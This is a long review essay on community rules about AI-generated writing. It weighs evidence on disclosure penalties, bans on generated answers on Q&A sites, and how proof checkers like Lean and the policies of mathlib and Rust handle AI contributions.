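In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tested an explanation for how disclosure affects trust. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the work and the result seem less authentically theirs. This resembles LessWrong's testimony argument, since readers doubt that the words express the author's own judgment.

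It is unclear how far these results apply to research, because a client is partly paying for a designer's effort, while a reader of a proof mainly wants it to be correct. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites similar penalties in journalism but mixed effects in advertising, and notes that all this evidence comes from American, Dutch and British samples.

### What happens with scientific abstracts?

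Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested something much closer to a research forum. They took abstracts of machine learning papers from before ChatGPT and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, make two more versions of each. In one it edited the original abstract, and in the other it wrote a new abstract from the rest of the paper. They recruited 69 readers, most of whom had recently submitted or reviewed a machine learning paper. They told about half of them which version they were reading and asked the others to guess. The readers then rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2:

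| Abstract | Average trust, readers guessing | Average trust, readers told |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew that a model had edited an abstract trusted it about as much as one they knew to be human-written. When these readers saw all three versions together, 55% liked the edited one best. Readers who had to guess how each version was written showed no clear preference.

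Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raises trust even in fully generated abstracts, but their figures hardly support this. Average trust in those abstracts rose by only 0.03. They based their conclusion on one score differing significantly from zero while the other did not, which doesn't show that the two scores differ from each other. Disclosure seems to have raised trust in the human-written and edited abstracts but not in the generated ones.

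The comparison also makes disclosure look better than it might elsewhere. Asking people to guess who wrote a text makes them suspicious. Their comments show that they looked for signs of AI, while readers who were told who wrote it paid more attention to evidence and results. The experiment therefore compares disclosure with suspicion rather than with ordinary reading. Its results may apply to a forum whose members already suspect every polished post, but they are weaker evidence about a forum whose members don't yet wonder whether posts are written by AI.

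The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 34 people read news articles. A detailed account of how journalists had used AI lowered trust, but a one-line notice did not, though readers who saw the notice spent effort looking for the machine-written parts. With so few readers, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in trust from the one-line notice.

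Leysen and colleagues tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes how six AI reviewers, including versions of Claude and Gemini, rate a paper. They took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, changed only the AI-use statement, and compared the ratings with those for a statement of no AI use. They knew of no study that had tested this with human reviewers.

Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to ratings. But three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step. The largest average drop was about half a point on a ten-point scale. All six gave lower ratings, by 0.2 to 4.1 points, to papers supposedly produced entirely by AI.

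Losing half a point in review can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer accepted the best 27.4% of papers. When a single accepted paper disclosed an agent's work, the reviewers that significantly penalized disclosure rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than a repeat review would have. Human reviewers may behave differently, and real conferences combine several reviewers' opinions.

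These studies suggest that experts and AI reviewers largely accept help with editing but are less comfortable with a model writing the text or doing the research. Schilke and Reimann's participants were harsher and penalised even proofreading. But they were judging a person, while Akpinar's readers were judging an abstract with no particular author in mind. Forum readers judge both the text and its author, since they remember who wrote a post and decide whether to read that person's next one.

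### Why honest authors may lose out

Suppose that disclosing AI use costs an author an amount of trust *d*, that exposure by someone else costs *e*, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. An author who cares only about trust should disclose if

*d* < *qe*.

If exposure harms an author twice as much as disclosure, disclosing is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. An author who runs a text through a good humanizer is much less likely to be exposed. At the 4% detection rate that Karr and colleagues found for one humanizer, exposure would have to be more than 25 times as harmful as disclosure for disclosing to be the better choice. Schilke and Reimann's finding that exposure is worse than disclosure therefore gives authors a reason to be honest only where somebody is likely to catch them.

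Readers also mistake undisclosed machine writing for human writing. Suppose a forum has 100 posts, 40 of them largely in a model's words, and only ten of those 40 authors disclose it. A reader who wants to avoid machine writing skips those ten posts, but a third of the remaining 90 are still largely machine-written. The 30 authors who didn't disclose benefit because their posts pass as human-written, and only the ten who did lose a reader.

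Some authors will avoid the penalty for disclosure without lying. Commenting on Tremlett and Francis's policy for the EA Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt warned that authors might choose a way of working that needs no disclaimer, even if it made their posts worse. Tremlett expected this to be fairly rare. Others can follow the rule with a vague disclosure. The statement that lowered papers' scores from Leysen's AI reviewers was plainer than most real ones, which tend to say that AI "assisted". Authors may therefore be penalized more for a clear statement than for an evasive one.

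### Could the penalty disappear?

Schilke and Reimann think the penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. Akpinar's results suggest that it already has for editing among machine learning researchers, all of whom had used language models themselves. But Schilke and Reimann also found that familiarity with AI did not remove the penalty, so wider use may not be enough. Among Akpinar's readers, 39% strongly supported disclosure, while another 35% were enthusiastic about AI but tended to oppose an obligation to disclose it every time.

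A penalty for disclosing AI use may also fade because disclosures stop being informative. If every paper has the same paragraph about polishing the text with AI, readers won't hold it against an author or learn anything from it.

Graded disclosures could help by separating minor uses of AI from major ones. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes matching disclosure to the risk of the use, because a yes-or-no statement doesn't distinguish language editing from data interpretation. Mohapatra and Pruthi would make disclosure mandatory for some tasks, recommended for others and optional for polishing. This should keep authors who only fixed grammar from being mistaken for those who generated a whole paper. But authors still grade their own use, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to understate it.

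Automatic labels, which the EA Forum adopted in July 2026, remove the choice of whether to disclose. Honest and dishonest authors get the same label for the same wording, unless the dishonest ones disguise it. Being labelled might damage trust as much as exposure by a third party, which Schilke and Reimann found to be the most damaging outcome. It could also do less damage, since scanning every post doesn't imply that any particular author hid something. Their experiments tested cases where someone else uncovered a person's AI use, so they don't settle how readers respond to automatic labels.

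Labels also can't show what many researchers most want to know. Asked to rate the need for disclosure on a five-point scale, researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey gave some of their highest ratings to generating synthetic data (4.02) and proposing hypotheses (3.54). Developing a conceptual framework also ranked near the top, well above drafting parts of the paper. A detector analyzes only wording, so a venue still has to ask the author to find out whether a model supplied the central idea.

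Nick Laing's argument that readers have a right to know whose words they are reading answers part of the complaint about unfairness. Laing wanted to be told at the top of a post if a model had written half of it, and would then probably not read it. On this view, losing readers by disclosing is not unfair to an author, because those readers never wanted the post. That is a good reason to require disclosure even if authors lose readers. But readers have the same right when authors stay silent, so the argument justifies a disclosure rule only if the forum also looks for undisclosed AI use.

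### When readers suspect a human author

People who used no AI can suffer the penalty too, because readers who act on suspicion will often penalise the wrong author. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers who had to guess whether AI was used judged human-written abstracts 32 times, and 18 times thought a model had generated or edited the text. They recognised only three of 33 fully generated abstracts as such. In an earlier study by Hadan and colleagues, which Akpinar and colleagues cite, peer reviewers also guessed poorly and found work less credible when they suspected that AI had written it.

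Writers working in a second language are especially vulnerable to suspicion of AI use. One of Akpinar's readers first thought a human-written abstract was by a "non-English speaker", then decided from its structure that a model might have written it. On the EA Forum, David T said he would rather read a non-native speaker's own thoughts with a few grammatical errors than a version improved by AI. Many readers may share this preference, but leaving in the errors doesn't protect an author from readers who take unusual phrasing as a sign of AI.

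These writers also have more reason to use AI. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use it. Any penalty for AI use would therefore fall more heavily on people elsewhere, even if detectors made no errors. Disclosure also carries a risk in anonymous peer review, because an author who reports using AI for translation reveals that they are probably not a native speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such statements from reviewers until they have finished their reviews. Conferences can do this easily, but a forum can't because it has no separate group of reviewers.

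An accusation of AI use can have severe consequences. Akpinar and colleagues describe a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in early 2025 for allegedly using a model in an exam. The university relied on faculty members' judgment that parts of his answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. He said he had used AI only to check grammar. The case shows how hard it is to answer an accusation based on style, though it doesn't prove that he was innocent. The consequences on a forum are milder, but a newcomer may leave after a single false accusation, and moderators would probably never learn why.

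If readers believe a false accusation, the accused author presumably loses as much trust as someone whose AI use a detector has correctly identified. The author may lose more in the argument that follows, as may have happened to the Wikipedia editor who had to deny using AI four times. Moderators can limit this harm by asking members to raise suspicions privately and to criticise the errors in a post instead of guessing who wrote it.

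Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that disclosure can also protect authors, because if a detector later flags their work, they can point to the earlier statement as evidence of what they did. This could help someone who reported light editing and kept the drafts. It helps much less if the author used no AI at all. At NeurIPS, declaring no AI use counted against authors whose position papers the detector had flagged.

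## Do these rules improve the quality of what gets published?

Evidence that machine-written text is bad doesn't show that a rule against it works, and researchers have studied the text much more than the rules. If half the machine-written answers on a forum are wrong and the forum bans them, the answers people read there may still get no better. Some members will ignore the ban, moderators may already have been deleting the worst answers, and people who wrote good answers with a model's help may stop writing.

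### How accurate are generated answers?

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers because they were often wrong but looked plausible. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, found support for both claims. They put 517 questions from the site to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked each answer against the human answer that the asker had accepted. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. In a separate test, 12 programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, often because it was thorough and well phrased.

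Those figures are now out of date. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) gave two models from mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a harder test of 482 Stack Overflow questions about large software projects. The models reached about 58% accuracy unaided, and about 64% at best when they could look up how a project's files depend on one another. They did worse on questions posted after their training data ended, and many of their high scores came from reproducing Stack Overflow answers word for word, so the 58% overstates how well they handled new questions. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

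*UQ* (2025) went further and gave models questions that nobody had solved. For 91 questions, human reviewers checked answers that had passed an automatic screen. They accepted answers to only 10 of those questions. This result is weak evidence of how often a model gets an ordinary question wrong.

None of these tests covers the models people use in late 2026. A community that bans generated answers because most are wrong would need to keep repeating the test. Better models reduce the average harm per answer, but moderators still have to check the answers, and each error takes more work to find. If half of all generated answers are wrong, a moderator has to check about two to find an error, compared with about twenty if 5% are wrong.

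### What happened when scientists adopted models?

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities. They dated each author's adoption of language models to the first abstract with statistical signs of a model's help, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

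Part of this increase may come from the method. The detector has more chances to flag authors when they post many papers, so the apparent start of their model use will tend to coincide with a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown that models caused the increase.

Their result on quality is more relevant to moderation. They scored the complexity of each abstract's language by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

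Wojtowicz and DeDeo's signalling argument predicts this result. But the comparison is only among AI-assisted papers, so it doesn't show that they are worse on average than other papers. Perhaps complex prose is a sign that a model did most of the writing, or perhaps authors with weak results ask for more polish.

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a related change in 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. Vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler, especially among authors in countries where English is not the native language. The study didn't measure research quality, so it supports only the point that elaborate vocabulary has become common and readers can infer less from it.

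Neither study tests the effect of a rule. arXiv allowed authors to use models throughout, so its papers show what happens under a permissive policy, but the studies have no comparable server that banned AI for comparison.

### Why Stack Overflow's decline can't settle the question

Stack Overflow looks like a better test because it did ban AI. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with one Russian and one Chinese programming site, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was of little use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites, but the votes that posts received had hardly changed.

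The trouble is that the ban came five days after ChatGPT. If *C* is the effect of ChatGPT's arrival and *B* is the effect of the ban, the comparison measures only their sum:

*C* + *B* = −25%.

ChatGPT might have reduced posting by 20% and the ban by another 5%. Or ChatGPT might have reduced it by 30%, and the ban restored 5% by reassuring people that a human would answer. The result for votes is just as ambiguous. Perhaps neither event affected quality, or perhaps generated answers lowered it and the ban restored it.

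Burtch, Lee and Chen estimated in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024) that Stack Overflow lost about 12% of its daily visits, while Reddit's communities for programmers showed no decline in posting. They attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. Their comparison can't isolate the ban's effect either, because the two sites differ in many other ways.

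The questions changed too, which makes simple before-and-after measures of quality misleading. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Advanced questions rose from about 15% of the total to 54% three years after ChatGPT's release, while basic ones fell from about a third to 7%. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) also found that questions became longer and harder. If people take the easy questions to a chatbot, a smaller share of the questions left on the site may get good answers, whatever the site's rule.

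Some declines also began long before ChatGPT. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a Stack Exchange site about the Ethereum blockchain. The share of answered questions with an accepted answer fell by 19.4 percentage points from 2016 to 2022, and by another 5 points by 2025. Anyone who looked only at the later years might blame ChatGPT or a ban for a decline that had started years earlier.

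Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, measured how large such false effects can be. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, then repeated the analysis for 66 pretend launch dates from before ChatGPT existed. Some of the pretend dates produced apparent effects as large as those in published studies. After the real launch, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities, but they had already been shrinking at about that rate each year. In the advice communities, Ibrahim and Zaki could rule out any decline larger than 3.4%.

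Gradual drift is a poor explanation for Stack Overflow's fall, however. Weekly posts had been dropping by about 7,000 a year, but starting in late 2022 they dropped by 20,000 in six months, nearly six times as fast. ChatGPT is the obvious cause, but how much the ban contributed is unknown.

### Comparing sites with and without a ban

Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing other Stack Exchange sites, because ChatGPT reached all of them at once but only some banned its answers. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) found 18 sites that had announced a ban by April 2023. They matched 15 of these with 85 similar sites that had not announced one, and compared how each group changed between the end of November 2022 and early April 2023.

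The bans seem to have reduced machine-written text. An early detector at first flagged similar shares of answers on sites that adopted a ban and sites that did not. The share later fell sharply on the sites with a ban and rose slightly on the others. The detector's errors make the exact shares unreliable, but it scored both groups the same way.

Ma and colleagues then looked at the number of questions and the share that received an accepted answer within eight hours. They used two statistical methods. The standard one can be biased when sites adopt a rule at different times, so they also ran one that compares each site only with sites that had not yet adopted a ban. In the table, figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect:

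| Estimated effect of a ban | All sites | Science and technology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, standard method | +13% | (+6%) | +22% |
| Questions, second method | (+7%) | (0%) | +17% |
| Promptly accepted answers, standard method | −3.3 points | (−0.7 points) | −6.7 points |
| Promptly accepted answers, second method | (−2.3 points) | (+3.8 points) | −11.4 points |

Only the results for sites about subjects outside science and technology hold up under both methods. On those sites, a ban attracted more questions, but fewer of them got a quick, satisfactory answer. The study also provides little evidence about Stack Overflow, since no site in the matched sample received more than about 525 questions in a week.

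The fall in quick answers could mean the bans removed useful ones. Ma and colleagues had two people rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions from across the network. Quick accepted answers fell by about 5 points on sites where ChatGPT had done relatively well and hardly changed where it had done badly. New questions came mainly to the sites where it had done badly. This suggests that a ban does the most harm where the model is good. Questions outside science and technology also became longer after a ban, so they may simply have taken more time to answer.

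But an accepted answer only has to satisfy the asker, who may not notice that it is wrong. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) asked human raters to pick the better of two answers to each question. Their choice matched the accepted answer 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The raters may sometimes have been wrong, but acceptance is clearly a rough measure of quality. The bans could have removed good answers, convincing bad ones or both.

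Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, studied bans on the same network with another method, but found that bans reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. They attribute this to people partly replacing the banned answers with even worse ones of their own, which then discouraged good questions. According to Ma and colleagues, programming sites dominated that study, which may partly explain why the two studies differ on whether bans attract or discourage questions. In both studies, bans left fewer questions resolved, at least quickly.

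A third study, *Unraveling the Impact* by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, is more favourable to bans. It compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex than AskProgramming's and received more upvotes, though people posted fewer of them. The comparison doesn't fully solve the problem of timing, because generated text may have made AskProgramming worse over the same months. The upvote result also fits poorly with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' finding that votes hardly changed relative to other sites.

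To check their explanation, Borwankar and colleagues asked 440 people how they would answer questions on a forum that prohibited AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 meant no change, people said they would put in more effort (0.62 on average) but show only slightly more depth of knowledge (0.11). Even if people do what they say, a ban may make them try harder without adding much expertise to their answers. Length is also a poor measure of quality. *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* associates AI use on Stack Overflow with shorter, more readable answers, which many readers would prefer.

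All these comparisons assume that sites with and without a ban would otherwise have changed in similar ways after ChatGPT's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Liu tracked 56 words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, leaving out Stack Overflow. These words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, but no more common on the third with the most editing. The difference was related mainly to how often authors revised their own answers, and corrections by other people added little.

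Liu had no record of which sites banned AI or when, so the data cannot show the effect of the bans. They suggest that a site's habits may affect how much machine text it receives, whatever its rule. Ma and colleagues matched sites on age, activity and subject, among other things, but not on editing. If sites with careful authors were also more likely to adopt a ban, some of the ban's apparent effect could be due to the authors instead.

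None of the studies of bans had experts check whether the answers were correct. Liu proposes rating the accuracy of answers from 2023 on the least and most edited sites. Rating accuracy on sites with and without a ban would test the rules more directly. ICML's randomised comparison of two reviewing policies avoids the problem of matching comparable groups, but too many reviewers ignored its ban for the comparison to show what full compliance would achieve.

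### Costs that quality scores miss

A rule can be worth having even if it doesn't improve the published posts. Suppose moderators receive 20 bad generated posts a day, spend ten minutes on each and reject them all. If software starts rejecting 15 of them automatically, readers see the same posts as before, but the moderators save two and a half hours a day. A study that scored only the published posts would show no effect from the rule.

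For LessWrong and the EA Forum, the only evidence of this saving in moderators' time is the moderators' own reports. They describe how many posts arrive and how tiring the work is, but don't give the hours spent before and after a rule. arXiv has better evidence because it has counted its support tickets, but Dietterich gave no waiting times to support the point about delays to good papers. These people know the work best, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they also wrote or enforce the rules and can report only the machine-written posts they notice.

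Research on Reddit has the same limit. Lloyd and colleagues' *AI Rules?* (2024) covers the rules that communities there adopted, and their *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) covers how moderators deal with generated posts. Moderators may miss many of these posts. As with Stack Overflow's banner trial, a fall in the number caught may only mean that people disguise them better.

A site can also lose its experts. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports research by Kenny Ching, who found that high-reputation users began leaving Stack Overflow faster in 2022. Ching argues that experts lose interest when their answers no longer stand out from a chatbot's. TechRadar notes that this happened despite the ban. But on the Ethereum site, the share of accepted answers written by users with a reputation of at least 10,000 had already fallen from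 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Experts evidently leave for other reasons too, and a ban on generated text won't bring those people back.

The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Borwankar and colleagues found fewer first-time contributors on Stack Overflow after the ban, and Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posts by first-time users fell by only about 8%, compared with about 22% for users with one to 100 previous posts. On the smaller sites, Ma and colleagues found that experienced users asked and answered a larger share of the questions after a ban. Nobody knows how many of the missing newcomers would have written something useful.

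Turning newcomers away can look like an improvement because it can raise the average quality of posts without making any post better. Suppose readers would rate a forum's 80 posts by established members 7 out of 10 on average, and its 20 posts by newcomers 5. The overall average is 6.6. A rule that keeps out all the newcomers raises it to 7, but some of the missing posts may have been excellent. The forum also loses whatever those newcomers would have written after a year of practice.

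Rules against machine wording probably burden some authors more than others. In Kusumegi and colleagues' study, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions produced 43% to 89% more papers after they started using language models, depending on the preprint server. The increase was 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If much of that difference comes from the effort of writing in a second language, a ban on machine wording most burdens the people who already found publishing hardest.

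Allowing machine-written prose can hurt outsiders too, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo argued. Kusumegi and colleagues likewise warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation and institution.

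## Does authorship still matter when the work can be checked, and can alignment research be checked?

Mathematicians and programmers have rules about AI contributions, mostly for reasons other than correctness. They still have these rules even though computers can now do much of the checking in mathematics and automatic tests do some of it in software, and even though it seems not to matter whether a professor, a hobbyist or a language model wrote a correct proof.

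### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The user states a theorem in Lean and gives a proof, often with commands called tactics that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, whoever wrote it.

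A proof can still pass without proving what its author claims. Lean lets users leave gaps with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms, but software can easily search for both. Checking that the formal statement means the same as the informal one is harder. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a formula can change the theorem. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Suppose a model proves that every "safe" AI system follows instructions, but defines "safe" so strictly that no system could qualify. Lean would still accept the proof. Someone therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, though not the proof.

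### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, using ideas from algebraic number theory. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the paper presenting the proof listed only "OpenAI" as its author. In a companion paper, nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

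On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a complete Lean version of the proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's model Sol had written its 1.2 million lines in three weeks. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 30 working weeks to read Sol's code, but Lean's kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to. For the first five weeks, anyone who could not follow the proof had to trust the mathematicians who had vouched for it, but after that they could rely on Lean and on whoever had checked the statement.

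### AI proofs on the Erdős Problems site

The unit distance problem is one of about 1,200 on Erdős Problems, a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023. Visitors can discuss each problem and don't need a reputation to be taken seriously. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument there that he had found without AI. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, replied that it had a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him that it didn't. A field where readers can test an argument line by line better protects outsiders, the people Wojtowicz and DeDeo expected machine writing to hurt most.

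The site's users have also seen that a correct solution may not be new. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a model had solved Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake because it tests only whether a proof is valid. Ten days later Barreto and Liam Price had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto used another AI tool, Aristotle, to certify that the proof was valid. Price does not have the mathematical background to verify such solutions, so the pair look for mathematicians willing to do it.

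Bloom has not banned AI proofs, but he keeps AI out of collecting and transcribing the problems. The site's community has published advice on making AI proofs more trustworthy. Bloom's main complaint, as he told Quanta Magazine, is about papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked for someone who can't check them: "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

A Lean version would settle whether such a paper is correct, but not whether anyone should spend a day on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released over 700 proofs at once. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a benchmark of open Erdős problems, links to the Lean proofs and papers for the benchmark problems that OpenAI's proofs solved. Mathematicians don't have to check all 700 for errors, but they still have to decide which contain an idea worth learning.

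### Why mathlib doesn't accept every correct proof

Mathlib accepts only code that Lean has checked, so its rules on AI must have a purpose other than catching invalid proofs. In September 2025 the library had just under 2,000 open pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes human review as the bottleneck on its growth. Reviewers judge whether a definition is general enough, whether it fits the rest of the library, and whether other people will be able to maintain it. In a Lean community discussion, Joseph Myers gave the example of an AI that might write 1,000 proofs from awkward definitions and tidy up each proof without ever pointing out that the definitions were the problem.

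Mathlib's disclosure rule began with a suggestion in September 2025. Rothgang (2025) argued in *policy proposal* that reviewers should know about AI use because people and models make different mistakes, so reviewers should look for different things. Violeta Hernández added that a model makes decisions its user may not notice. Niels Voss warned that people would hide their AI use if reviewers held it against a contribution.

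The resulting rule requires contributors to explain which tools they used and how, vouch for all the code, and understand it. Mathlib does not ban AI, but its contributor guide says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code missed its standards "by a large margin". That judgment predates Sol. A mathlib maintainer who looked at Sol's code in the summer found some of it decent and some of it horrible, although it proved some very hard theorems.

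MathOverflow is a site for research mathematicians on the same network as Stack Overflow. An October 2025 version of its policy accepts AI help with editing and translation if the author documents it, but requires the mathematics to come from people. This is nearly the reverse of LessWrong's rule, which restricts a model's wording but not its ideas. One of MathOverflow's reasons was that people who ask there want an expert's answer and could have asked a chatbot themselves. Another was that AI could not consistently answer research-level questions, but the results of 2026 have made that reason out of date.

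### Should an AI proof meet a higher standard?

In *Discussion*, Buzzard (2025) started a debate on this question by posting a slide from a talk by the mathematician Emily Riehl. Riehl proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated text as a proof until a system such as Lean has verified it. She deliberately set a higher standard than people have to meet. A person who leaves a gap in a proof can often fill it when asked, and a theorem is often true even if the written proof has a mistake. A model can produce a fluent argument even when it can't fill the gaps and the theorem is false.

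Timothy Chow replied that if someone has properly vetted an argument, its origin shouldn't matter. He also doubted that anyone could separate human proofs from machine proofs. Chow had sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that depended on a computer algebra notebook, and he asked whether Riehl's rule would have disqualified it. His most practical objection was that most people will deny using AI if admitting it means months of extra work with a proof assistant. Jason Rute had already met a mathematician who got the key idea for his thesis problem from a model and did not want to admit it.

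The incentive problem has shrunk since that debate. In November 2025, Chow cited two mathematicians who had struggled for days to get a Lean proof of a very simple fact. By June 2026, a model could translate a hard theorem and all its dependencies in three weeks. An author with access to such a model can satisfy Riehl's requirement with little work and so has less reason to lie, but authors who can't afford one are worse off.

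Tao thought origin mattered for another reason. People looking for a proof try several strategies, and some of the insight they gain from the failures affects how they write up the one that works. A machine's proof may pass every test without containing any of that insight. He suggested that authors publish more of their exchanges with a model, because he had found one AI system's intermediate attempts more interesting in some ways than its final results. Voss thought publishing every conversation would be like publishing a search history. People can also supply the missing insight afterwards. Van Doorn now takes proofs from a model, works through them until he understands them, and simplifies and generalises them.

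### Why passing tests is not enough for Rust

Software tests are weaker than proofs. They check a program's results on chosen examples, so they only catch mistakes in cases that somebody thought to include. But even much better tests would not solve the problem that led the maintainers of the programming language Rust to write a policy on LLMs. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, announced on 5 August that five of the project's teams had adopted the policy for the main code repository, which had 1,281 open pull requests.

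Nelson, who originally wrote the policy, explains that most of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea and takes a good approach, which a test can't determine. Reviewers also used to treat a polished pull request as a sign that its author understood the code and might stay to help maintain it. They put up with long discussions partly because they were training a future colleague, but that reason no longer applies if the author pastes reviewers' comments into a chatbot and pastes back its replies.

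The policy lets contributors use a model to analyse, check and review work, but restricts using one to create it. They may submit AI-created code only if they disclose it, include tests, keep away from critical parts of the compiler and find a reviewer who has volunteered for such work, and no one else has to read it. People must write the public documentation and the error messages that users see. As a rule of thumb for doubtful cases, the Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* tells reviewers to refuse AI-generated code wherever "wrong code does not look wrong". A subtle error in a compiler can introduce faults into other people's programs long after the compiler's own tests have passed.

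Rust asks contributors on a form whether they used a model, so reviewers don't have to work it out. A reviewer who doubts the answer can report the case privately to moderators. Nelson asks reviewers not to accuse anyone, because "style is not evidence". Reviewers may close a pull request whose description doesn't match its code, since the mismatch shows carelessness whoever wrote it. Nelson accepts that moderators can't enforce every part of the policy. The policy requires disclosure so that moderators can act on what a person did and consider intent only when they decide how to respond. The rules are four months old, and the project hasn't published data on whether people who submit AI-created code learn from it or come back.

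### Separate venues for machine-made work

Some communities prefer to keep machine-made work in a separate place. Tau Ceti is a Lean library in which people plan what mathematics to include and AIs write all the code. AIs also review the code using published criteria that people wrote, which include checking for statements that mistranslate the mathematics or are empty. Mathlib's contributors may adapt anything from Tau Ceti, but Tau Ceti's organisers won't push material into mathlib.

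Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin go further in a plan quoted in thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. They propose a library called "merely true", which would accept any contribution that Lean accepts, without human review. It would still refuse anonymous accounts, because Lean can reject a false theorem but can't stop someone from deleting other people's work, and the organisers would want to know whom to hold responsible.

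Servers for AI-made papers exist too. SocArXiv's *AI Policy* gives the example of aiXiv, which accepts work produced by language models, and explains that authors need to know where different kinds of work belong. A separate server helps SocArXiv's moderators, but it helps readers less than a separate Lean library does. Readers can build on a theorem in a Lean library without reading its proof, whereas they have to check a claim in a machine-written social science paper as carefully as they would anywhere else.

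### Which alignment research can anyone check?

Alignment research ranges from work that is as easy to check as mathematics to work that is much harder to check. Lean can check the proof of a theorem about how an agent with certain goals will behave. But it can't show whether the theorem's definition of an agent describes any real AI system, and in alignment that is often the disputed part.

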